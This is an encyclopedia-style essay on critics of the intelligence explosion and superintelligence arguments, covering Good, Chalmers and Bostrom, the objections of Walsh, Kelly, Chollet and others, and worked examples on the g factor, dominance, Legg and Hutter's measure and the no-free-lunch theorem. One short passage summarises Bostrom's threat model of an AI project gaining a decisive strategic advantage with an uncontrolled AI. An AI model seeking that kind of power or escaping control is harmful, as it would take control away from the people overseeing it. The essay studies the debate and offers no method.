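# Late-2010s critiques of superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

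## The idea of an intelligence explosion and its critics, 2016 to 2019

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines able to design better machines do so repeatedly, until they far surpass human intelligence. The British mathematician I. J. Good described it in the 1960s. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made it central to *Superintelligence*, a book about minds far more capable than the best human ones and the danger they might pose. The worry had spread well beyond philosophy by that December, when Stephen Hawking told the BBC that a full artificial intelligence might redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans could not compete with it.

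Between 2016 and 2019, several technologists and scientists criticized the idea of an intelligence explosion as confused or improbable. They included the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, the computer scientists Toby Walsh, François Chollet and Melanie Mitchell, the writer Kevin Kelly, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They wrote separately, mostly for general readers, and disagreed about what was wrong with the idea.

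### Good's argument

Good (1962) first sketched the idea in an essay. He reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and reach "the baby Newton and better" for a little more money. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an explosive development in science to follow.

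Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good gave the argument the form in which it is now usually quoted. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make". Most quotations leave out Good's proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He was still enthusiastic about the prospect. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

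In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the step that Good had left implicit. He argued that if people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it will also be better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Because people designed the first machine, the new one is more intelligent than the first, and the same reasoning applies to each successor. In symbols, let $D(x)$ be the intelligence of the best machine that a designer of intelligence $x$ can make, and let $h$ be the human level. If $D(h) > h$ and $D(x)$ increases with $x$, then $D(D(h)) > D(h)$, and so on for each later generation.

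That reasoning implies that intelligence keeps rising, but not that it explodes, because the steps may get smaller and smaller. Chalmers therefore split the argument into three stages: machines will match the average human, then pass the most intelligent human, and then go as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He used the term "superintelligence" only for the last stage. He allowed centuries for the first stage and decades for each of the others, barring "defeaters" such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. He also acknowledged that the argument assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that it can be compared between systems.

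### Bostrom's version

Chalmers complained that academics had neglected the subject and left it to internet forums, popular books and workshops. Bostrom's book did much to change that, and it became the critics' main target. In a lecture at Gresham College in London, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) quoted a version of the book's deliberately loose definition, which Bostrom himself admits is vague, in which a superintelligence is an intellect that does far better than today's best human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks explained that breadth matters because computers had long outperformed people in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess. Even a chess program that no grandmaster can beat is therefore not a superintelligence.

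Bostrom considered several routes to such a mind, including the emulation of human brains and the biological enhancement of living ones, but the critics wrote almost entirely about artificial intelligence. For the speed of the process he proposed a simple model, which *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, states as follows:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

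Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply all the effort. Once the system is good enough to contribute to its own design, optimization power grows along with its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linear if recalcitrance rises as fast as the effort does. Bostrom called a passage from human level to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. He gave no unit for measuring intelligence, an omission that several of his critics used in their arguments.

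Finally, he argued that a project that got through the intelligence explosion ahead of its rivals might gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to shape the future as it liked. Unless its builders had solved the problem of controlling the AI, he thought the result would probably be a catastrophe.

### Five premises

Good's reasoning and Bostrom's conclusion together need five premises.

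1. Intelligence is a magnitude that designers can raise.
2. Machines can exceed the human level.
3. Designing minds is itself an intellectual task, so a smarter machine does it better.
4. Each improvement makes the next at least as easy.
5. Greater intelligence brings greater power.

Premise 1 gives "more intelligent than" a meaning across very different minds. Premise 2 is that $D(h) > h$, and premise 3 is that $D$ rises with $x$. Together, these three premises give Chalmers's rising sequence. Premise 4 turns the sequence into an explosion. Premise 5 makes the explosion matter to people outside the laboratory, so someone who denies it can accept the other four without worrying.

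Bostrom's warning also depends on the claim that a very intelligent machine might pursue goals harmful to people. Cegłowski and Pinker both disputed that claim too, but it mainly concerns whether an intelligence explosion would be dangerous rather than whether one would occur.

### The critics and what they published

Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, presented the first and most limited of the critiques, *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, at a conference of AI researchers in February 2016. He assumed that intelligence is measurable and predicted superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, so he granted premises 1 and 2. He disputed premises 3 and 4. He argued that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability at the task, and that a machine whose every improvement is half the size of the last would never more than double its intelligence. The computer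 scientist Roman Yampolskiy replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that he had reached similar conclusions but gave more weight to the chance of runaway improvement. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) judged Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive".

Cegłowski spoke at Web Camp Zagreb on 29 October 2016 and published the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). The talk is comic but raises serious objections. Against premise 1, he said that nobody can define intelligence except by pointing at people, so nobody knows whether it is a quantity that can be maximised. Against premise 4, he said that trained neural networks have no part that one could keep tweaking to improve them, short of retraining them on more data. Against premise 5, he said that Stephen Hawking, though brilliant, could not have talked a cat into a cat carrier. He spent much of the talk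 on what he called the outside argument, that belief in superintelligence resembles a religion and does its believers no good. That may be a reason for suspicion, but it does not refute any of the five premises.

Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a broader case in an April 2017 essay for the online magazine Backchannel. He set five "heresies" against five assumptions that he attributed to believers in superhuman AI. Kelly wrote that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept (premise 1). He also argued that no mind is general-purpose and that human-like thought in silicon will cost too much to be worth building (premise 2 on its most familiar reading). He said that the effort and resources going into AI grow exponentially, but he could find no evidence that its performance does (premise 4). He argued that discovery depends on experiments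 as well as thought, and he called the belief that only a lack of thinking holds back progress "thinkism" (premise 5). He applied the same point to the making of minds, which touches premise 3. He ended by acknowledging that he could be wrong and that the probability of some kind of singularity was greater than zero.

Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a founder of the robot maker iRobot, wrote about bad forecasting in general. In September 2017 he published an essay on his own site about the "seven deadly sins" of predicting the future of AI, and MIT Technology Review carried an adapted version. One sin is to argue about a future technology as if it were magic and so had no limits, which he thought people did with general AI (premise 5). Another is "exponentialism", the assumption that a run of rapid gains will continue (premise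 4). He also warned against inferring from a machine's success at one task that it has the wider ability that a person who could do it would have, an error that makes premise 2 look closer to being met than it is.

Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" late in 2017. The essay disputes every premise except premise 2. Chollet denied that general intelligence exists, arguing that every intelligent system is specialised for its own problem and surroundings. He also denied that exceptional intelligence gives its owner exceptional power, citing people with very high IQs who do not take over the world. He argued that a superhuman AI could not build an intelligence greater than its own, just as a single human cannot, because that takes a whole civilisation, and he thought civilisation's progress was roughly linear. Eliezer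 Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted the essay at length and disputed it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Pinker had been a sceptic longer than any of them. Walsh quotes him as saying in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a defence of the idea of progress, he described fear of superintelligent machines as misplaced. He objected to treating intelligence as a limitless power to solve any problem (premises 1 and 5), and he saw no reason why a clever machine would want to dominate anyone.

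Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, published *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, a book about how readily people overestimate what AI systems can do, in October 2019. In a *New York Times* essay on superintelligence that same autumn, she argued that human intelligence is tightly integrated and depends on common sense, emotion and a body. She doubted that anyone could raise one part of it, such as rational calculation, to superhuman levels on its own. Her argument challenges premise 1, and therefore premise 2 for the foreseeable future.

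### Where the critics disagree

Cegłowski and Kelly, writing within six months of each other, took opposite views of how far intelligence could exceed the human level. Kelly observed that temperature, space and speed are all finite, concluded that intelligence must be finite too, and asked, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" Cegłowski, setting out Bostrom's case, saw "no a priori reason" to think people were anywhere near the limit. He added that a cheetah might look like the fastest thing possible to someone who had never seen a motorcycle, and that for all anyone knows the smartest possible mind is twice as smart as people, or sixty thousand times. He never withdrew this point in his later objections. Kelly's argument, even if sound, shows only that a limit exists. Walsh was more careful, finding no reason to think human intelligence close to the limit and little reason to think the limit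 far above it.

The critics also disagreed about whether superhuman machines were coming. Walsh expected them within his colleagues' working lives or soon after. Chollet expected them to be created over centuries by "civilization as a whole", not by any individual person or machine. Brooks said that nobody knew whether artificial general intelligence could exist, but he thought that if superintelligences did arrive, they would follow a long succession of less intelligent and merely annoying machines, which would give people time to adapt. Kelly thought that machines would exceed people in many dimensions, but that no single machine would do so in all of them.

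The disagreement over premise 1 is more fundamental because it determines which other objections a critic can make. Walsh's objection that each improvement is smaller than the last requires a scale for comparing improvements. If Kelly is right that no such scale exists, diminishing returns to intelligence are as meaningless as accelerating ones. Kelly himself has to set aside "the recurring problem of a single dimension" to ask whether humans are at the maximum.

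Kelly and Cegłowski also drew different practical lessons. Kelly agreed with the wider aims of OpenAI and others who wanted to engineer friendly AI. He compared the risk to an asteroid strike, and thought it deserved some preparation but should not be a basis for general policy. Cegłowski thought the worry was itself harmful because it distracted the people who ran the technology industry from the surveillance system they were building.

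The critics are hard to judge as a group because their claims differ. A machine that outdid people in nearly every field, built through decades of work by thousands of researchers, would refute Kelly but roughly match Walsh's prediction.

### What AI could do in 2017

The AI systems these writers knew were narrow. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, learned from scratch by playing against itself and surpassed all human players after three days. Other neural networks recognised speech or sorted images into thousands of categories. Walsh and Cegłowski both attributed the recent progress largely to bigger data sets and bigger networks, and neither saw any sign of learning algorithms that improved themselves.

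Brooks gave the most concrete picture of AI's limits. A program of the time could label a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park, but it could not answer what shape a Frisbee is, whether a person can eat one, or whether a three-month-old baby can play. He wrote in MIT Technology Review that researchers had to prepare special code, special training data and a custom learning structure for each new kind of problem.

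The machines of 2017 were narrow, and the critics relied heavily on this fact. Chollet cited Go programs and image classifiers, along with octopuses and humans, as evidence that all intelligence is specialised. But the narrowness of existing machines is weak evidence about future ones unless there is some reason why intelligence must be narrow. Chollet offered a mathematical theorem as such a reason, and Kelly offered the engineer's rule that no design can be best at everything. Brooks and Cegłowski relied mainly on the examples of existing machines. Yudkowsky, in his MIRI reply, drew the opposite conclusion from the same machines. If AlphaGo Zero could surpass all human knowledge of Go in three days, he saw no strong reason why a more general system could not surpass human understanding of how to reason well. His evidence was thin too, because Go has fixed rules and a program can play itself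 millions of times, with a clear winner after each game to show whether it played well.

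## Is intelligence a single quantity?

Good's argument treats intelligence as a quantity that one machine can have more of than another, and Bostrom's equation describes how fast that quantity changes. Kelly rejected both. In the first of his "heresies," he argued that intelligence has too many dimensions for "smarter than humans" to mean anything.

### Kelly's ladder and his space of minds

Kelly complained that technical people tend to picture intelligence as Bostrom graphs it, on a line with a small animal at one end and a genius at the other. This treats intelligence like loudness in decibels, which makes it easy to imagine a machine increasing it. He compared the line to the old ladder of being, which ranked every animal below humanity, and to the popular belief that evolution progressed from fish through reptiles and mammals to people. He preferred a chart by the biologist David Hillis,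 in which species branch outwards from a common centre and all the living ones sit on the rim. Bacteria, cockroaches and humans each have three billion years of unbroken reproduction behind them, so none is more evolved than the others.

Kelly's main evidence came from animals. If intelligence were one dimension, zoologists should be able to rank any group of animals by it. Kelly named eight, including a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale, and knew of no evidence for ranking them. He didn't think the eight were equally intelligent either, because animals think in remarkably different ways. A squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is dim in other respects. A writer in The New Atlantis who endorsed Kelly's essay added that dogs read human voices and faces in ways that chimpanzees cannot, and crows use tools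 in ways that dogs cannot, so it makes little sense to ask which of the three is the most intelligent.

Kelly replaced the line with a space of possible minds, in which each mind is a combination of types of cognition, such as deduction, spatial reasoning or long-term memory, and each type has its own dimension. He had already argued, in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015), that human intelligence occupies only a small corner of this space, and he expected engineers to fill other parts of it. He compared this to the invention of the aeroplane, whose inventors were inspired by flapping wings but ended up with propellers bolted to a fixed wing, a way of flying unknown in nature. Kelly thought people would want to call such a machine smarter than themselves when it solved a problem that had defeated them, but that "different" was the accurate word.

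The evolutionary part of Kelly's argument is weak, because falcons are faster than snails even though their ancestries are equally long. The animal list is better evidence, although the lack of a ranking may partly reflect how hard animals are to test. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, and that people who design tests for animals may favour human senses and motives without noticing. Kelly conceded at the end of his essay that someone might yet discover a universal metric.

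Cegłowski attacked the same premise by questioning how intelligence is defined. In the section of his Idle Words talk called "The Argument From Wooly Definitions", he listed five things that "general intelligence" can mean: human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, the ability to model human behaviour, proficiency with language, and the capacity to predict the future correctly. An argument that starts with one of these meanings and ends with another proves nothing. He was especially suspicious of the idea that intelligence is like processor speed, so that any sufficiently smart entity could emulate a less intelligent one, however different their designs. He suggested that human-level intelligence might instead be a trade-off, and that anything much smarter might be crippled by existential despair.

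One reply is that something can be dangerous even if no one has defined it. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares intelligence to a forest fire, which burns people whether or not they understand its chemistry. Something about human brains has let people do what no other animal has done, however philosophers define it. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the lack of a definition means there is nothing to worry about. It does not address Cegłowski's narrower doubt, because something can be real and dangerous without being a quantity that anyone could maximise.

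### Three claims in one

Kelly's heresy combines three claims.

1. Intelligence has many components.
2. The components do not rise and fall together.
3. Nobody can therefore rank minds by intelligence.

Hardly anyone disputes that intelligence has many components, but very little follows from that. Human bodies also have many measurements, yet a tailor can infer a good deal about the others from height, because people with long legs tend to have long arms. How useful a single number for intelligence would be depends on whether its components rise together, which has to be measured. Even if they don't, the conclusion that no mind is smarter than any other needs further argument.

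### The general factor in human test scores

In people, the components of intelligence do rise together to a considerable extent. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a general factor, or g. Even the writer in The New Atlantis acknowledged the pattern in a postscript, but denied that it weakened Kelly's case.

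A small example shows where the factor comes from. Suppose that a large group of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial reasoning, and that the scores on each pair of tests have a correlation of 0.5. If each test is scaled to have a variance of 1, the total variance is 3, and the correlations form the matrix

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The simplest way to extract a general factor is to find the weighted combination of the tests that accounts for the most variance. The amount it accounts for is the largest eigenvalue of $R$. Here the three tests are interchangeable, so the best combination weights them equally. Multiplying $R$ by the vector $(1,1,1)$ gives $(2,2,2)$, so the largest eigenvalue is $1+2(0.5)=2$. The other two are $1-0.5=0.5$ each. The general factor therefore accounts for 2 of the 3 units of variance, or two thirds, and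 correlates at about 0.82 with each test.

The remaining third is large enough that some people can be good with words and bad with maps. Legg and Hutter describe a compromise now popular among psychologists, a hierarchy with g at the top and more specialised abilities below it. Intelligence can therefore have both a general factor and many components.

The calculation does not explain why the scores are correlated. Suppose there are three independent abilities, A, B and C, and the vocabulary test draws equally on A and B, the arithmetic test on B and C, and the spatial test on A and C. Any two tests share one of their two abilities, so every correlation is 0.5 and the matrix is exactly the one above. A single factor still accounts for two thirds of the variance, even though nobody in the group has a general ability. Psychologists still argue about which explanation is closer to the truth.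 Chalmers notes that many researchers think g lies at the core of cognitive ability, and cites the statistician Cosma Shalizi for the view that it is a statistical artifact.

The cause matters a great deal for machines, because a correlation measured in one population may not hold in another. People's brains share one basic plan, and good health or schooling probably helps most of their abilities together. A pocket calculator has perfect arithmetic but no vocabulary. If a thousand calculators were added to a sample of a thousand people, the correlation between arithmetic and vocabulary would become negative. Kelly's example of the squirrel illustrates the same point about species.

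IQ scores, which psychologists use to estimate g, therefore mean little outside the human population. They are also relative, with the group's average set at 100. In 2007 Legg and Hutter warned that a machine might earn a respectable IQ with a collection of special-purpose programs for number series and verbal analogies, yet be almost useless at anything else. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, observe that language models now score above the human average on such tests, which does not by itself establish that they have human-level general intelligence. At best, they write, IQ puzzles correlate with a wider set of abilities "in one species". Machines built on similar lines might still have a general factor of their own, and researchers have since reported one among language models, but they had to test the models to find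 it, because Spearman's discovery of g in humans did not show whether machines would have one.

### Better on every dimension

The main reply to Kelly does not depend on a general factor of intelligence. The computer scientist Ed Felten made it in 2017 in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten had no view on whether human intelligence has one dimension or many, and he thought the question was open for machines. But he called it "not correct" to infer that "smarter than humans" is meaningless if there are many dimensions. He gave the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting accurately, hitting with power and judging which pitches to swing at. Every major-league centre fielder is still vastly better at the job than Felten, because each of them is far better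 than he is at every one of those skills.

Mathematicians call this relation dominance. One list of scores dominates another if it is at least as high in every place and higher in at least one. Give four minds marks out of ten for memory, arithmetic and language:

$$P=(6,7,5),\quad Q=(8,9,7),\quad R=(9,2,3),\quad S=(5,6,8).$$

$Q$ dominates $P$, so no choice of non-negative weights for the three abilities can reverse their order. Neither $R$ nor $S$ dominates the other. If the abilities count equally, $S$ scores 19 and $R$ scores 14. If memory counts eight times as much as each of the others, $R$ scores 77 and $S$ scores 54. Kelly's view is wrong about $P$ and $Q$ but right about $R$ and $S$, whose order depends wholly on what the judge cares about.

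How often minds resemble $P$ and $Q$ depends on how correlated their abilities are. If $n$ abilities are independent and two minds are drawn at random from the same population, the chance that one dominates the other is $2^{1-n}$, which is one in four for three abilities and one in 512 for ten. If the abilities are perfectly correlated, one mind always dominates. So Kelly's animals are hard to rank because evolution gave each of them strengths that the others lack. These odds don't apply to a machine that engineers design to beat people at everything, because it isn't drawn at random.

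Kelly half accepts the reply. He says that squirrels exceed humans at one type of cognition, so he allows comparisons within a dimension. He also predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". This amounts to claiming that no machine will dominate humans, which can be true or false only if the comparison has a meaning. His evidence is that two centuries of industry have produced machines that beat people at running, lifting or precise cutting, but no single machine that beats an average person at everything physical. The precedent is reasonable but shaky for software, because developers can join many specialised programs behind one interface. Kelly expected something like this when he wrote of integrating modes of thought into ever more complex "societies of mind".

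A commenter on Felten's post raised a better objection. People know the component skills of a centre fielder fairly well and can measure them objectively, but the commenter doubted that they know the components of intelligence equally well. This is a real problem for comparing minds by their inner faculties. It is less of a problem for comparing their results at tasks, since nobody needs a theory of cognition to see which of two systems writes better programs or proves more theorems. Good had already defined his ultraintelligent machine by its performance at intellectual activities.

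Believers in superintelligence do not need to claim strict dominance. Bostrom's definition, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote it, requires an intellect to greatly exceed human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A machine that lost to people at a few odd tasks, or to squirrels at finding acorns, could still qualify. But someone has to choose which domains are "of interest", and Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that such choices are anthropocentric, since a dolphin could equally well rate humans poorly for their weak echolocation. This objection is strong against any claim to measure intelligence as such. It is much weaker when people ask whether a machine could outdo them at science, persuasion or war, because the human choice of domains is the right one for that question.

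Felten replied that if machine intelligence stays multi-dimensional, machines will pass humans gradually, in more and more dimensions, rather than at a single moment. He thought this had been going on for years. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that machines will ever surpass humans in every dimension. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence" that mixes superhuman insight with errors few people would make, and they think humans will probably keep some advantages for as long as the architectures differ. Different architectures do make it likely that machines will make different errors from people, but it is less certain that people will always be better at something.

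### Legg and Hutter's single number

Dominance leaves many pairs of minds unranked. To rank them all, somebody has to choose weights, and Legg and Hutter made the most ambitious attempt to do so on principle. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and distilled them into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By a wide range they meant every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, so their "general" covers all computable problems and not merely the ones that the real world presents. The formula is

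$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of environments, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in the environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

For example, three environments whose shortest programs are 2, 3 and 10 bits long have weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1024. A specialist scores about 0.001 if it is perfect in the most complex environment and collects no reward in the other two. A mediocre learner scores 0.1875 if it collects half the reward in each of the two simpler environments and none in the complex one. For this reason, Legg and Hutter rate Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, below a very basic program that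 keeps a table of which actions have produced reward so far.

The weighting rests on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person answers 10, although the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits the four numbers and makes the next one 58. An agent in an unknown environment has to guess in the same way, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that on average rewards it for preferring simple guesses. They also use the unequal weights to answer critics who cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which averages over all problems equally.

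A drawback of Legg and Hutter's measure is that simple environments determine nearly all of an agent's score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while the score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe than another gets about a millionth of the weight. Someone who thinks that intelligence shows in complicated situations has no reason to accept these weights. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would score. They supposed that people would cope with very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for handling human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might do nearly as well.

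A second arbitrary element is the choice of programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, because the length of the shortest program depends on it. They admit that a different reference machine can change which of two agents scores as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents and simple reference machines, but had no elegant way to remove it. The score also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the measure as a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

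Chilson and Schwitzgebel think every attempt of this kind will fail because, if one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. They are probably right that no set of weights is uniquely correct, as Legg and Hutter's difficulty with the reference machine illustrates. But if one agent does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, it scores higher with any reference machine. The choice of weights affects the ranking only when each agent does better than the other in some environments. A score can also be useful even if it is partly a matter of convention, like the points table that athletics officials use to rank decathletes. The Epoch Capabilities Index now similarly combines AI models' benchmark results into one score.

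### What an explosion requires

If we know only that $Q$ dominates $P$, we know which is ahead but not by how much. Bostrom's equation also requires the size of the difference, because a rate of change in intelligence can be calculated only if intelligence is measured as a number. Chalmers wrote that if intelligence grows explosively on one measure, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it does not. For example, a quantity that doubles every year rises by the same amount every year on a logarithmic scale, though the order of the machines is the same on both scales. Kelly's criticism therefore weakens claims about the speed of an intelligence explosion more than it weakens the claim that machines could become superior to people.

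Chalmers tried to defend the argument for an intelligence explosion by replacing intelligence with two specific capacities. An increase in the first, $G$, brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with more $G$. The second, $H$, is something that people care about, and large enough increases in $G$ always produce some increase in $H$. If people can build a system with more $G$ than they have, $G$ explodes unless something intervenes, and $H$ increases too. His example of $G$ was programming ability, and his example of $H$ was a particular kind of reasoning. Each of these is much easier to define than intelligence, and the argument can still be made about one of them even if intelligence has all the dimensions Kelly describes.

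The general factor plays a smaller role here. Chalmers accepted that correlations found among people may not hold for other systems, and that nobody should assume better programming brings more wisdom or happiness. But the argument needs the link between $G$ and $H$ to hold only for one type of machine that can go on producing improved machines of the same type, not for every possible mind.

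## Is human intelligence general or specialised?

In his 2017 essay, Chollet denied that general intelligence exists, in people as well as machines. He therefore rejected a claim often made by those who expect an intelligence explosion, that the human mind proves a single mind can be good at a very wide range of things.

### The octopus and the corner

Chollet argued that an octopus's intelligence suits it to being an octopus, and that human intelligence is "specialized in the problem of being human", in a passage that MIRI quotes. He asked what would happen to a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean, and doubted that it would learn to use the eight limbs or survive more than a few days. He argued that a human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes that sit in a moving head, and that it needs these expectations before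 it can begin to take control of a body.

Chollet gave more examples of how human intelligence is specialised in *François Chollet*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said people are born knowing something about objects, time and creatures with goals, and children pick up language easily because their brains come prepared for it. But people have little working memory and find it hard to think even five or ten years ahead. Every intelligent system has "some degree of generality", he said, but it is always specialised in one category of problems.

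Kelly placed human intelligence in a small corner of the space of possible minds and denied that this space has a general-purpose region at its centre. He wrote that the human type of mind evolved to keep our species alive on this planet. Applying the engineer's rule that no design can be best at everything, he argued that a mind built like a Swiss army knife might do many things passably, but specialised agents would do each of them better.

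The rule that specialists beat all-rounders at their own skill holds between designs with the same resources. Suppose a mind has 100 units of resources to share among ten skills. An all-rounder that puts 10 into each will lose to a specialist that puts all 100 into one. But an all-rounder with 2,000 units can put 200 into every skill and beat both. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, and neither restriction applies to a data centre. A specialised machine of the same size might still beat the large all-rounder at any one job, but both machines could outperform people.

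### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet also claimed to have a proof that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He wrote that "we know this for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem, which he summarised as stating that no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems. For the theorem to apply, "general" has to mean good at every possible problem, including those that never arise in the real world.

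Three-bit strings illustrate the theorem. There are eight, from 000 to 111, and at first all are equally likely. A rule for predicting the third bit from the first two must give one answer for each of the four possible openings (00, 01, 10 and 11), so there are $2^4=16$ such rules. Each opening belongs to two strings, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so whatever a rule predicts after that opening, it is right about one string and wrong about the other. Every rule is therefore right in exactly four cases out of eight. The rule "repeat the second bit" succeeds on 000, 011, 100 and 111, the opposite rule succeeds on the other four, and always predicting 0 does just as well as either.

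More data would not help. If every string of 1,001 bits is equally likely, a thousand zeros in a row are no reason to expect another zero.

The result lapses when some strings are likelier than others in a way that links the third bit to the first two. Suppose that 000 and 111 each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six strings have 1/12 each. The rule "repeat the second bit" is now right with probability

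$$\tfrac14+\tfrac1{12}+\tfrac1{12}+\tfrac14=\tfrac23,$$

and the opposite rule is right only a third of the time. A predictor that expects things to stay as they are has an advantage in this world, which is slightly more orderly than the first.

*No Free Lunch*, a set of lecture slides from TU Berlin, states a version of the theorem for search programs that examine one point after another. All search methods have the same expected results if and only if the values at different points are independent draws from the same distribution. In that case, the values already examined give no information about the next one.

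*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often cite the no free lunch theorem to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists. It traces this mistake to the assumption that all possibilities are equally likely, which implies that training data provide no evidence about anything outside them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that if the theorems applied to the real world, general learning would be "essentially futile", which contradicts experience. Chollet's argument would rule out learning by people and octopuses as well as by machines.

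The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a remark that MIRI quotes, more bluntly called the theorem the trivial statement that nothing beats brute-force search on random instances of a problem, and said that citing it to set limits on AI was "not a promising sign". In his own post, Aaronson found some valuable criticisms in Chollet's essay but nothing that came close to showing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's near-certainty on the other side.

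The theorem remains relevant even though the real world is not random. The computer scientist David Wolpert, who helped to prove the original results, explains in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021) that they are not limited to the case where every possibility is equally likely. Loosely speaking, as many ways of assigning the probabilities favour method A over method B as favour B over A. In the three-bit example, if 010 and 101 have probability 1/4 each and the other six strings 1/12 each, "repeat the second bit" is right only one third of the time, and its opposite is right two thirds of the time. Calling a learner good in general is therefore a claim about the world as well as the learner.

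*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) shows, without using averages, that no program can be a universal learner, because every learner fails on some tasks where another succeeds. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, one can construct a sequence that always does the opposite of what the program predicts. The program is always wrong on that sequence, but a second program that runs the first and reverses its answers is always right.

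The theorem shows that no program has universal intelligence. But the sequence that defeats a program is built specifically to defeat it, and a mind can fail on such sequences while still outdoing people at physics, persuasion and programming. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the limits of practical ability are near the human level.

This leaves the question of why the real world should suit some learners better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that if learning algorithms are purely data-driven, as the theorems presuppose, each one must have a built-in bias, which itself needs a justification. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) offers an empirical justification, arguing that the learning problems people care about share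 a good deal of structure and that the biases of neural networks fit that structure well. Philosophers since Hume have asked what justifies assuming that the world will stay orderly, but brains and machines both rely on that assumption, so doubts about it do not count against machines in particular.

### Yudkowsky's ladder of predictors

Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but denied that it mattered. In an earlier note on the website Arbital, *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, he had written that such theorems hold across all conceivable universes, but that people live in an unusually orderly one. In his answer to Chollet, he also tried to show that one mind can sensibly be called more general than another in an orderly world. His examples all involve predicting the next flip of a coin, or the next output of some device that produces heads and tails.

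The least general predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.73. No predictor can do better on a coin with exactly that bias. But on a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time, someone betting by this rule would pick heads on every flip and lose 93% of the bets.

Above it comes Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from the assumption that the coin may have any bias, with all biases equally likely. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives

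$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

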